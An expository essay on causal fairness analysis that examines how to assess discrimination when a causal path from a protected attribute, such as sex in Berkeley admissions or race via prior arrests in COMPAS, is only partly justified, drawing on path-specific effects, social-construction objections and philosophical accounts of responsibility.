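# Partially fair causal paths: assessing discrimination when a causal pathway is only partly justified

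## Causal paths and the assumption that each is fair or unfair

Causal fairness analysis is a family of methods for assessing discrimination by tracing how a protected attribute influences a decision. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a decision should not unfairly depend. The methods exist because a gap between groups can have many explanations. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) lists discrimination, prior disadvantage, measurement error, unequal opportunity and legitimate qualification, "or some combination of these mechanisms". An analyst draws the possible causal paths from the attribute to the decision, labels each one fair or unfair, and measures the influence along the unfair paths.

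Labeling each causal path fair or unfair doesn't work when a path is only partly justified. A woman may apply to a department that rejects most of its applicants because she prefers the subject, because teachers steered her away from the alternatives, or for both reasons. The path through her choice of department is then partly fair, meaning that its influence on the decision is justified only in part.

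Graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s is the standard example in this literature. The university as a whole admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) recount in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that women had applied to more competitive departments, and that after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether the overall gap was discriminatory depends on how one judges the fairness of the path through department choice.

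### Graphs, counterfactuals and effects

In a causal graph, points stand for variables, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable influences the second. In the admissions graph, A is the applicant's sex, D is the department and Y is the admission decision. A causal path is a chain of arrows leading from A to Y, and this graph has two. On the direct path, A→Y, two applicants with the same qualifications and the same department get different treatment because of their sex. The other path, A→D→Y, runs through the department. D is therefore a mediator, which is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that in turn influences the decision.

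Only chains that begin with an arrow out of A count as causal paths from A. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) give the example of an employer who hires on educational background alone, in a population where education also influences religious belief. Hiring rates will differ between believers and non-believers, even though belief has not influenced anyone's application.

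To measure the effect along a path, analysts use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened under other conditions. Let a stand for "woman" and a' for "man". Y(a) is the decision an applicant would have received as a woman. Y(a, D(a')) is the decision if the admissions office treated the applicant as a woman but the applicant had applied to the department they would have chosen as a man. No one experiences both conditions at once, but Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, make sense of such mixtures by splitting the cause into parts. For example, a non-smoker who wears a nicotine patch has a smoker's exposure to nicotine but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. For sex, the comparable split is between the sex an admissions officer sees on the form and the sex that shaped the applicant's earlier life. Experiments that send out identical résumés under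 different names do something similar for race, since they vary only what the employer sees.

Four effects follow, with E standing for the average over applicants:

- The total effect compares everyone as women with everyone as men: E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a')].
- The direct effect changes sex in the eyes of the admissions office and leaves departments as men would choose them: E[Y(a, D(a'))] − E[Y(a')].
- The indirect effect keeps the treatment that women get and switches only the department choice: E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, D(a'))].
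- A path-specific effect changes the attribute along chosen paths and holds it fixed along the others. If sex also influenced qualifications, Q, the effect along A→Y and A→D→Y together would be E[Y(a, D(a), Q(a'))] − E[Y(a')].

Some invented figures make these concrete. Suppose there are two departments of the following kind.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share applying to the easier department | 70% | 30% |
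| Admission rate in the easier department | 60% | 50% |
| Admission rate in the harder department | 20% | 20% |

Overall, 48% of men and 29% of women get in, so the total effect is −19 percentage points. The direct effect is calculated by weighting women's admission rates by men's spread across departments, which gives 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%. This is 7 points below the men's 48%, so the direct effect is −7 points. The remaining −12 points come from the path through department.

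The indirect effect can also be defined another way, which can give a different result. Chiappa and Isaac's main definition starts with men and gives them women's departments: E[Y(a', D(a))] − E[Y(a')]. With the same figures, this is 32% − 48%, or −16 points, because the harder department lowers a man's chance of admission by 40 points and a woman's by only 30. The direct and indirect effects then sum to −23 points, which is larger in magnitude than the total effect. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that the two kinds of effect need not sum to the total. In a linear model the definitions agree, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the effect along several paths is the sum of those products. Anyone who calls a fraction of a path's effect unfair first has to say which definition of the effect they are using.

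The arithmetic above also assumed that observed admission rates indicate what would happen if people changed departments. That assumption is safe only if no unmeasured factor, such as research experience, influences both the department and the decision. If such a factor exists, the direct effect may not be identifiable, meaning nobody can compute it from the available data and the stated causal assumptions. Nabi and Shpitser object to deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes computable. They call this "redefining success", because a model that departs from the analyst's own beliefs about the world no longer measures discrimination in that world.

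### What a label changes

None of the four effects measures unfairness until somebody has labelled each path fair or unfair. For admissions, Chiappa and Isaac measure unfairness by the total effect if A→D→Y is unfair, and by the direct effect alone if it is fair. In the invented example, the same data and graph therefore give an unfairness of 19 points if the path is labelled unfair and 7 points if it is labelled fair.

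The path through department choice can reasonably be labelled fair or unfair. Chiappa and Isaac write that rejecting women more often because of the departments they apply to could be fair with respect to the college's responsibility, but unfair with respect to society's if women avoid certain departments because of open or hidden discouragement. They add that the second arrow, from department to admission, could itself be unfair if a college lowered the admission rates of exactly those departments that women choose. They hold that choosing a label takes ethical and sociological judgement, and that a dataset alone may not settle it.

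The appropriate statistical test also depends on how the paths are labelled. If every path from A to Y is unfair, a fair prediction should be statistically independent of A (demographic parity). If every path is fair, the prediction may differ between groups but should be equally accurate for each. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, both sides applied tests without first labelling the paths. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. The developer replied that within each risk category, black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate. Chiappa and Isaac argue that both tests are wrong if race affects the records along an unfair path, for instance because police patrol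 some neighbourhoods far more heavily than others. A model that predicted those records perfectly would have equal error rates but would fully reproduce the effect of the patrols.

### How the two labels became standard

The earliest of the definitions in this line had no labels at all. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction Ŷ fair to a person with attribute a and features x if changing the attribute would leave the distribution of the prediction unchanged:

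P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a), for every y and every a'.

Every causal path from A counts against the predictor here, including the one through the department. The simplest way to comply is to predict only from variables that A does not influence.

Counterfactual fairness looked too strict for the Berkeley case, so Kusner and colleagues relax it in a supplement. They judge the higher rejection rate of women acceptable if the arrow from sex to course choice represents a choice under the applicant's control. In that case, on their view, free will overrides whatever cultural conditions lay behind the difference. They also define a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness, in which the analyst lists the unfair paths and the condition applies only to those. Their argument covers applicants who chose freely and, by implication, those who did not, but it does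 not address an applicant whose choice was only partly free.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied the label to variables. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if some causal path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They describe this as the sceptic's viewpoint, on which every path is unacceptable unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as a person's name. The two viewpoints have different defaults, but on both, a path is either acceptable or unacceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues knew that a fuller treatment would judge the legitimacy of each path separately, but set it aside as "tedious in practice".

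"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" proves that, even after the analyst has named the resolving variables, no test that uses only the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether an optimal predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, because different causal graphs can generate identical data. Both the graph and the labels on its paths must therefore come from somewhere other than the dataset.

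Nabi and Shpitser judge fairness path by path. They define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along "disallowed" paths, which depend on the domain. For example, a physical fitness test may be reasonable when hiring for construction work but not for accountancy, so the path from gender through the test to the hiring decision may be allowed for one job and disallowed for the other. They then fit a predictive model while keeping the disallowed effect between a lower and an upper bound. In their unconstrained model of the COMPAS data, changing race from white to black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Constraining this odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%.

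Those bounds let some of an effect through, but only as wrongful influence that the modeller will tolerate, and the path itself stays disallowed. Somebody who thinks a path is partly fair, with 40% of its effect justified, is making a claim about what is right, and would want to keep that 40% even if removing it had no practical downside.

The last of the early definitions applies the fair and unfair labels to individual decisions. According to Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, a decision is fair to a person if it matches the one they would have received had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. In the Berkeley example, the decision on a woman's application is fair if it would have been the same had the college treated her as a man while her department stayed the same. This treats the path through department choice as fair. An earlier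 version of the paper, Chiappa and Gillam (2018), *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, describes the effect through department choice as not unfair, and the published version adds "as far as the college is concerned". Chiappa and Isaac leave the label open. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, assume that cultural pressure explains the departmental differences, and so label the path unfair. Overlapping sets of authors thus gave the same path both labels within about two years, without any new data about Berkeley.

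### A partly fair path and a variable with mixed inputs

In a footnote to the admissions example, Chiappa and Isaac write that a path "could also be only partially fair", and that they omit this case for simplicity. Oneto and Chiappa repeat the remark in their main text and also omit the case. Later readers have sometimes left out the uncertainty as well. For example, *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) reports that Chiappa and Isaac label the department path fair.

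Suppose that, in the invented example, the women who applied to the harder department did so partly from interest and partly because of discouragement. Labelling the path fair gives 7 points of unfairness, but counts none of the discouragement as unfair. Labelling it unfair gives 19 points, but counts the women's own interests as a harm done to them. Anyone who gives some weight to both interest and discouragement will want a figure in between, which neither label can produce.

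Chiappa's method handles a similar-sounding situation, in which a single variable is influenced along one fair path and one unfair path. Suppose that in school mathematics, biased marking lowers girls' marks by 2 points, each point on the mark leads a pupil to take half a course more in later years, and girls prefer to take one course fewer whatever their marks. Assume for the sake of argument that the preference is fair and the marking is not. Both influences affect the number of courses taken, but the graph keeps them on separate paths, one directly from sex to courses and the other through the mark. Chiappa's procedure uses the model to work out what is particular to a given pupil, removes the unfair influence on her mark, and recomputes everything downstream. A girl who took 4 courses gets a corrected value of 5, because the biased marking lowered her total by one. The procedure leaves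 the effect of her preference in place; removing that too would have produced 6.

Chiappa and Isaac's general rule is to use corrected versions of all variables that are "(partially) unfairly influenced" by A. The word "partially" describes the variable, and each path into it is still labelled either fair or unfair. For choice of department, the single arrow A→D mixes fair and unfair influence. A linear model gives this arrow one coefficient, which sums the effects of preference and discouragement, so this kind of correction can remove all of the influence of sex on department or none of it. An analyst could try to represent preference and discouragement as separate variables, and each new path might then be simply fair or unfair. If no such variables are available, the analyst has to divide the coefficient some other way, which will need a moral judgement as well as a model.

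### Later work

Later research has refined other parts of this approach but still labels each path as either fair or unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes an admissions committee that accepts the effect of race through college preparation but rejects the effect through test scores, because scores may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the tests. The example treats the test-score path as simply illegitimate, although scores presumably measure some preparation too, which makes the path a natural candidate for being partly fair. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise has each pathway "adjudicated as fair vs. unfair depending on the context".

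*Mind the Gap* (2024) sorts causal paths into three categories based on business necessity, the legal idea that a practice with unequal results may stand if the organisation needs it. A path may fall outside business necessity, satisfy it weakly, or satisfy it strongly. If the path falls outside, the protected attribute must have no effect along it. Under weak necessity, the attribute's effect on the prediction score must equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path, and the step that turns the score into a yes-or-no decision must not add any further effect. Strong necessity lifts the restriction on that step. These categories define more precisely what an allowed path permits, but each applies to the path as a whole, so none fits a path that an assessor considers half justified.

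The few papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed here suggest that labeling each path either fair or unfair is still the norm, though other papers in this large field may treat partly fair paths explicitly. *CausalPre* (2025) defines a classifier as "justifiably fair" if every causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome contains at least one admissible variable. Declaring the department admissible would therefore justify the whole path A→D→Y, including the part due to discouragement. *PopResume* (2026), which concerns AI systems that screen résumés, sorts mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies and computes a separate effect for each set. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) applies the same division to test questions, treating a group difference as permissible if it runs through ability and unfair if it bypasses ability.

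Two recent papers deal with degrees, but not with the degree to which a path is justified. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, extend path-based fairness to continuous attributes such as age. They want a predictor to carry no influence along "not-allowed" paths and to reproduce the real influence along "allowed" ones. When no predictor can do both, their algorithm makes an adjustable trade-off between the two goals, but each path is still classed as allowed or not allowed. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) finds that the degree of unfairness varies between job applicants. Its estimates are near zero for most applicants and around 0.6 for a cluster of 100 to 200, nearly all of whom had applied to be sales representatives. This variation between applicants doesn't establish how much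 of any one path is justified.

Zanna and colleagues come closer to the problem by observing that a variable such as education or occupation can be a legitimate mediator in one causal account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. They want auditors to record such disagreements openly instead of settling them by default. They address rival accounts of the same variable, but when a path is partly fair, both accounts can be true of the same applicants.

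## Recognising a path that is only partly fair

People call a causal path partly fair for at least six reasons, and several can apply at once. The fault may lie in how the mediator came about, how it was measured, or how the decision-maker used it. There may also be no fault, if the assessor is simply unsure. It helps to work out which reasons apply before choosing a percentage, because starting with the percentage can mean correcting the wrong thing.

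| Situation | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| One arrow stands for several mechanisms | Women choose a department partly from preference and partly because teachers steered them | If the objectionable mechanism stopped, would the group difference in the mediator shrink without disappearing? |
| The mediator is tainted | A performance rating reflects both skill and the rater's bias | Would two equally skilled people from different groups get the same rating? |
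| The mediator has too much weight, or somebody has rigged the later arrow | A college cuts places in the departments that women choose | Does the mediator change the decision more than its relevance warrants? |
| Different parties bear different responsibilities | Schools discouraged the applicants, and the college only received their applications | Does the label change when a different party is under assessment? |
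| The path is fair for some people and unfair for others | Some women wanted the harder department, and others followed bad advice | Would a fuller account of each person lead to different labels for different people? |
| Assessors are unsure or disagree | One auditor accepts arrest records as evidence of risk, and another rejects them | Would better evidence or argument push the label towards wholly fair or wholly unfair? |

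### Where the fault lies

In the invented admissions figures, 70% of women and 30% of men apply to the harder department, and the path through department lowers women's admission rate by 12 percentage points. If only 54% of women would apply there once teachers stopped steering them, the path would then lower the rate by 7.2 points, so the steering accounts for 4.8 of the 12 points, or 40%. Whether the other 60% is fair depends on whether the assessor accepts the remaining preference as the women's own. If somebody has measured preference and steering separately, redrawing the graph may separate their effects.

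A tainted mediator can show a gap between groups that do not actually differ. For example, a manager who gives women lower ratings for the same work creates a gap in ratings without any gap in skill. School grades are harder to classify. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu gives the example of Jamal, a black student whose grades depend both on his knowledge and on a school environment hostile to black students. If the hostility leads teachers to mark his work down, his grades understate what he knows. If it stops him learning, his grades are accurate, but he knows less than he would have in a better school. Comparing equally knowledgeable students would reveal only the biased marking. An employer might reasonably correct for that bias and still want to know what Jamal can do now. Courts have also had to decide when a decision-maker may rely on a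 tainted variable.

*Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (Mhasawade and Chunara, 2021) uses dashed arrows to represent inherited unfairness. A dashed arrow out of a variable is discriminatory only to the extent that its effect comes from an unfair arrow into that variable. The arrow from rating to promotion would be dashed, since a panel may use the part of the rating that reflects skill. This comes close to marking a path as partly fair, but the analyst must first label the arrow into the rating as unfair.

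Sometimes the mediator is accurate and the fault lies in how it is used. Suppose that, at the college that lowers admission rates in the departments women choose, the harder department admits 20% of its female applicants but would have admitted 30% without the cut. Without the cut, the path would lower women's admission rate by 8 percentage points instead of 12, so the cut accounts for a third of the effect. The women's reasons for applying don't affect this calculation. An employer can cause a similar problem unintentionally by giving a typing test heavy weight for a job that involves little typing. In both cases the mediator should be left as it is, because the applicants' choices and test scores are accurate, and the correction should be made to the admission rate or the test's weight.

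When several actors share responsibility for a path, its fairness usually depends on which actor is being assessed and is not a matter of degree. Rahmattalabi (2022) argues in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* that an analyst has to specify when an actor perceives the protected attribute, and that this makes it possible to assign unfairness along a path to the actors responsible. In hiring, the analysis could start when a company first reads a résumé, at the interview, or as far back as the applicant's college education. A company might treat everyone equally from the résumé stage onwards and still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination. The path through education could then be wholly fair when the company is assessed but wholly unfair when society is, and an unjustified share of 0.5 would be wrong for both. The assessor therefore needs to name the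 party under assessment.

When people differ, an average share can be correct for the group and wrong for every member of it. In the admissions example, 40 in every 100 women apply to the harder department but would have applied to the easier one as men, assuming that nobody switches the other way. Each of these women has a 30-point lower chance of admission as a result. Perhaps all 40 felt both influences, and each would have had a 40% chance of applying elsewhere without the steering. Or perhaps teachers steered 16 of them outright and the other 24 wanted the harder department all along. The group loses 4.8 points to steering either way. But correcting by 12 points (40% of 30) for each of the 40 women is right only if all of them felt both influences. Otherwise, 16 women get back less than half of what they lost to steering, and 24 get 12 points they have no claim to. Admission rates alone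 don't show which case is true.

### Uncertainty about the label

An assessor might instead think there is a 60% chance that the department path is wholly fair and a 40% chance that it is wholly unfair. Multiplying 40% by 12 points gives 4.8 points again. When teachers' steering accounts for 40% of the effect, 4.8 points is the size of a harm that ending the steering would remove. For the unsure assessor, 4.8 points is not the size of any harm, because the unfair amount is either 0 or 12 points.

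Evidence also changes the two kinds of 40% differently. Better data on steering might move the estimate from 40% to 35% or 45%, and more certainty would narrow the range around the estimate. Better reasons for a label should move the unsure assessor's 40% towards 0% or 100%.

Averaging can also change the verdict. Suppose a regulator tolerates up to 5 points of unfair effect. The averaged figure of 4.8 passes, even though the assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that the true figure is more than double the limit. If one auditor says 0 and another says 12, neither believes the average of 6, and readers of the audit would never learn that the two disagreed. Somebody deciding how much money to set aside for possible compensation might sensibly budget for the expected value of 4.8 points, but the audit should still state the two possible amounts and the odds.

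More data may not end the disagreement. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a mediator that fully explains the relation between a protected attribute and an outcome, but that some people might still consider biased because they attribute the group difference to external causes. Even when a path really is only partly fair, assessors can be unsure of the share. They might think, for example, that steering explains between 20% and 60% of the effect. The width of that range shows how uncertain they are, which is separate from the degree of fairness that the share itself represents.

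### Prior arrests in the COMPAS tool

Several of these situations occur together in COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the exact method secret, but Chiappa and Isaac gather from public reports that it combines a 137-point assessment at intake with facts such as age and the number of prior arrests. Defendants get a score from 1 to 10, which court officials see as low risk (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). In Broward County, Florida, the tool rated 58% of black defendants and 33% of white defendants as medium or high risk. According to the records, 52% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

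One path runs from race through prior arrests to the score. The number of arrests is a tainted mediator, because an arrest depends on what both the person and the police did. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for crimes that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Two people equally likely to reoffend may therefore have different chances of another arrest. The paper also finds that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes varies with the offender's race, although some researchers had regarded those arrests as almost free of racial bias.

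Comparing people with the same number of arrests can hide this problem. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates how many offences a group committed by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate, the share of offences that lead to an arrest. Suppose two groups of equal size have 200 arrests each, but police make an arrest for one offence in five in the heavily patrolled group and one in ten in the lightly patrolled group. The heavily patrolled group has then committed 1,000 offences and the lightly patrolled group 2,000. A tool that gives both groups the same scores will look fair to anyone who matches people on arrests, although the heavily patrolled group committed half as many offences. The bias in risk tools looked fairly modest when the 2023 paper matched people this way, but the paper warns against trusting that result for this reason.

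The same bias can affect the outcome that the tool predicts, since the data record only the reoffending that came to official notice. This matters for any audit that compares COMPAS scores with recorded outcomes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds a gap of 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method, in recorded recidivism between otherwise similar black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Earlier estimates of racial bias in arrests are similar in size. The paper treats this match as a strong indication, though not conclusive proof, that biased arrests explain the gap. That caution seems right, because two figures can be close for unrelated reasons, and people who look similar in the dataset may differ in ways it doesn't record.

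The arrow from race to prior arrests reflects more than biased recording. Besides uneven patrols, Chiappa and Isaac mention racial discrimination, which may make the influence stronger or more unfair. Real differences in offending may also contribute, and some of those may stem from earlier disadvantage. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the score gives prior arrests too much weight, because the formula is secret.

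Responsibility is also divided. In Rahmattalabi's account of the criminal justice system, discrimination in stops, arrests and charges adds to a person's criminal history, which raises the chance of future charges. The police may be responsible for the extra arrests, and the developer for using arrest counts without adjusting them. The path may also be fairer for some defendants than for others. A simple count treats three arrests for burglary the same as three for possessing small amounts of drugs on a heavily patrolled street.

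Researchers disagree about this path as well. Nabi and Shpitser assume, for illustration, that using prior convictions is fair, and so count only the direct path from race as discrimination. Convictions are a stricter measure than arrests, but they inherit some of the same bias, because people who were never arrested can't have them. Other disagreements are about which arrows belong in the graph, and assigning a path an unjustified share can't resolve those. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) allows that prior counts could be either a mediator or a confounder. If they are a confounder, race doesn't influence them, so there is no causal path through them to call fair or unfair. Similarly, *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) uses a graph in which race influences age, whereas *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023)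 treats the two as associated without race causing age.

### The objection from social construction

All of this assumes that race or sex is distinct from its effects on arrests or department choice. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny this. They reject modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Path-specific effects depend on modularity because quantities such as Y(a, D(a')) switch one arrow and leave another unchanged.

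Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones, which make a thing what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but August doesn't cause summer in the Northern Hemisphere; it is part of what summer means there. They argue that religion is constituted in the same way. Belief in papal infallibility is arguably part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask about the effect of being Catholic "apart from" it. An individual Catholic can reject the belief without detaching it from the category. In a modular model, by contrast, every Catholic could swap Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a temple without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects.

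They hold that sex is like this too. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. On their view, these facts are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society. Changing women's department choices to match men's would therefore change what "woman" means, and we could not assume that admissions officers would respond to the new category as they do to the present one.

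Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend this view with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational or unkind, but most people wouldn't call this discrimination in the sense that applies to sex. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a type, rejecting them would become discrimination in that sense. So the moral significance of the direct path depends on whether the indirect ones exist. They conclude that separating direct from indirect effects has little moral or metaphysical justification.

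If they are right, a partly fair path is more problematic than an ordinary one, because the assessor has to separate sex from department choice and then separate preference from discouragement within the arrow that joins them. A girl's preferences form in a society that already associates mathematics with men, so she may never have had a preference that this association hadn't influenced.

Hu's 2019 essay adds two objections to path-specific methods. To correct Jamal's grades for the unfair influence of race, an analyst has to describe his white counterpart, Greg. Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly black school. Greg might have 3.7 at the same school, 3.9 there after an adjustment for the school's racial gap, or 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby after an adjustment for the national gap. These gaps are real, so causal facts alone don't determine which Greg is right. Hu also objects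 that the method is circular. We decide whether we labelled the paths correctly by checking the results against our moral judgements, and we change the labels if the two don't match, so it is unclear what the causal reasoning adds.

The circularity objection seems overstated. People do revise their judgements when they learn about a path, as many did on hearing that women at Berkeley had applied to more competitive departments. An assessor can also be certain that biased marking is wrong without knowing how much of a gap it explains. The question about Greg is harder, and it can be answered only if the assessor says which practice the correction is meant to undo. If the complaint is about marking at Jamal's school, the national gap is irrelevant, and the gap at the school is a starting point at best, since marking may explain only some of it.

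### How much of the objection survives

Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the problem is not the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, so a reply has to do more than point to a clever experiment. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts that race may be a social construct but denies that this rules out causal tests. By analogy, a painting's authenticity affects its price because of how society values art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test the effect on price, but a researcher can change the signals of authenticity and see what buyers offer.

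The résumé experiments work the same way. The applicant's race stays the same, but the new name is one they would plausibly have had if they were white, so a change in callbacks is evidence that race affects callbacks. Weinberger also argues that giving up on causal claims would cripple anti-discrimination law, because it has to distinguish an employer who rejects people because of their race from one who simply dislikes a particular applicant.

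Weinberger admits that the method has limits. Academics restaged a 2016 American presidential debate with the candidates' genders swapped, using actors who copied the original words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and some found him effeminate. This doesn't show that gender hadn't hurt Clinton, because audiences read the same smile differently in a man and a woman. A fair test would have to change the gestures too, and it isn't clear where the changes would stop. Weinberger thinks that a claim about the effect of gender no longer has a clear causal meaning when the list of signals has no natural end.

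*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) probably gives the best general reply, because it addresses modularity itself. It models race as a high-level variable that summarises many lower-level features. The analyst states which features make up race and which lie outside it. Changing race then means changing the features that make it up, so nobody has to imagine race changing while its parts stay fixed. Applied to admissions, this turns the objection into a decision the assessor has to defend, about whether department choice is part of what sex is. If it is, there is no causal path from sex to department, and nothing to divide. If it lies outside, the path exists and the assessor can ask how much of it is justified.

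The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that empirical tests of discrimination need a sociological theory of what race is and a moral theory of just treatment, but they don't consider such tests impossible or misguided. They observe that some researchers hold constant a feature that those researchers seem to regard as part of perceiving race. This would be an error in measuring the whole effect of perceived race. It could be reasonable in measuring discrimination, but the choice would then rest on a moral view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Weinberger likewise calls it a "substantive normative assumption" that an employer who considers qualifications isn't thereby discriminating.

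These replies help less with a partly fair path than with the direct path, because a new name on a résumé doesn't change where a woman applied or how often police arrested a man. Asking what she would have done had she lived her whole life as a man raises the constructivist objection. An assessor can avoid much of it by asking about a practice instead, such as how many women would apply to the harder department if teachers stopped steering them, or how many prior arrests a defendant would have if police made arrests at the same rate per offence everywhere. Neither question requires changing anyone's sex or race. The unjustified share is then the part of the path's effect that would disappear if the practice ended.

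Modularity is still an assumption here, but it is more believable for small changes. If one school changes its careers advice, the social meaning of being a woman will stay much the same, so estimates from existing data may still apply. Those estimates probably wouldn't apply if a whole society stopped associating mathematics with men. The assessor still has to explain why steering is wrong and why the remaining preference is acceptable.

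*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* divides the racial disparity in the COMPAS data among pathways, but presents the result as a "distributional pathway decomposition" rather than an identified causal effect of race. Such figures can indicate how much of the disparity is associated with prior arrests under a given graph, but not how much of it would go away if the police changed where they patrol.

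## Deciding how much of the path is justified

The unjustified share of a path, written u, runs from 0 for a wholly fair path to 1 for a wholly unfair one. If teachers' steering accounts for 40% of a path's effect, u is not necessarily 0.4. Moral and legal standards can give very different values for u because they differ on whether the party under assessment should answer for the steering, and on whether the women's remaining preference is acceptable.

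### Whose conduct counts

Under the narrowest standard, a decision-maker is responsible only for what it did itself. In the invented admissions figures, steering accounts for 4.8 of the 12 percentage points that women lose through the department path. If schools did all the steering, u is 0 for the college. If the college did a quarter of it through its open days, it is responsible for 1.2 points, and u is 0.1. For the education system as a whole, u could be 0.4.

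This standard puts the burden on whoever could have stopped the practice, which seems right for blame and damages. It is less convincing as a test of whether the outcome is fair, because several institutions could each contribute a little, or nothing anyone can prove, and women would still end up with fewer places.

### Choices made under unjust conditions

Another standard depends on whether a choice the applicant made under unjust conditions still justifies its results. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, trace this philosophical debate to the early 1980s. Ronald Dworkin held that people are responsible for the tastes they identify with, so society owes nothing extra to somebody with expensive ones. He made an exception for addictions and compulsions people would rather not have. G. A. Cohen replied that childhood resources shape preferences too. Somebody who grows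 up poor may struggle in an under-resourced school, come to dislike education, and eventually identify with that dislike. Cohen would not hold this person responsible for the resulting low wage, whereas Dworkin presumably would.

Suppose teachers steered a girl away from engineering at 15, and by 22 she loves the crowded subject she took up instead. Her application to that department is her own choice under Dworkin's test, but the steering still counts under Cohen's. Thomas Scanlon holds that people can be responsible for a choice, whatever caused it, as long as they thought about it and weighed the alternatives. She would pass his test if she had a fair idea of what engineering was like.

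The tests also need different evidence. Dworkin's and Scanlon's tests require asking applicants about their reasons, which admissions records rarely contain. Cohen's test requires evidence about how schools treated the applicants.

### Roemer and Barry on effort

The economist John Roemer and the political philosopher Brian Barry disagree about the same problem in a way that can be measured. (The position that economists call Barry's comes partly from Roemer's account of it.) Both separate circumstances, which people can't control, from effort, which they choose, but circumstances influence effort. Bricard, Jusot and colleagues (2013) give the example of smokers' sons in *Inequality of Opportunities in Health and the Principle of Natural Reward*. On Barry's view, a smoker's son is as responsible for smoking as anybody else, while on Roemer's he is less responsible than the son of non-smokers.

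Roemer (2002) wants a person's final condition to depend, as far as possible, only on effort. He groups people with the same circumstances into types. People in some types make less effort on average than people in others, but no individual caused that difference, so Roemer treats the distribution of effort within a type as a circumstance too. He then measures a person's effort by their rank within their own type.

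In the school mathematics example, biased marking and preference each reduce the number of courses girls take by one. If the two groups otherwise have the same spread, a girl who took 4 courses ranks as high among girls as a boy who took 6 does among boys. Roemer's method, with sex as the circumstance, therefore treats her like the boy with 6 courses. Barry would treat her like a boy with 4. Treating only the biased marking as a circumstance would treat her like a boy with 5, making the unjustified share 0.5.

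In a linear model, let C stand for circumstances, E for effort and Y for the outcome:

Y = αC + βE + other causes

E = δC + e

Here e is the part of effort that circumstances don't predict. Barry counts only α, the direct effect of circumstances, as unfair, while Roemer also counts βδ, the effect of circumstances on the outcome through effort. So u for the path through effort is 0 on Barry's view and 1 on Roemer's.

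This looks like a return to the two labels, but Roemer's method leaves open what counts as a circumstance. In the admissions example, where the direct effect is 7 points, the results are:

| Standard | Unjustified share of the department path | Total unfair effect |
|---|---|---|
| Barry: the choice of department counts in full | 0 | 7 points |
| Roemer, with only the steering as a circumstance | 0.4 | 11.8 points |
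| Roemer, with sex as a circumstance | 1 | 19 points |

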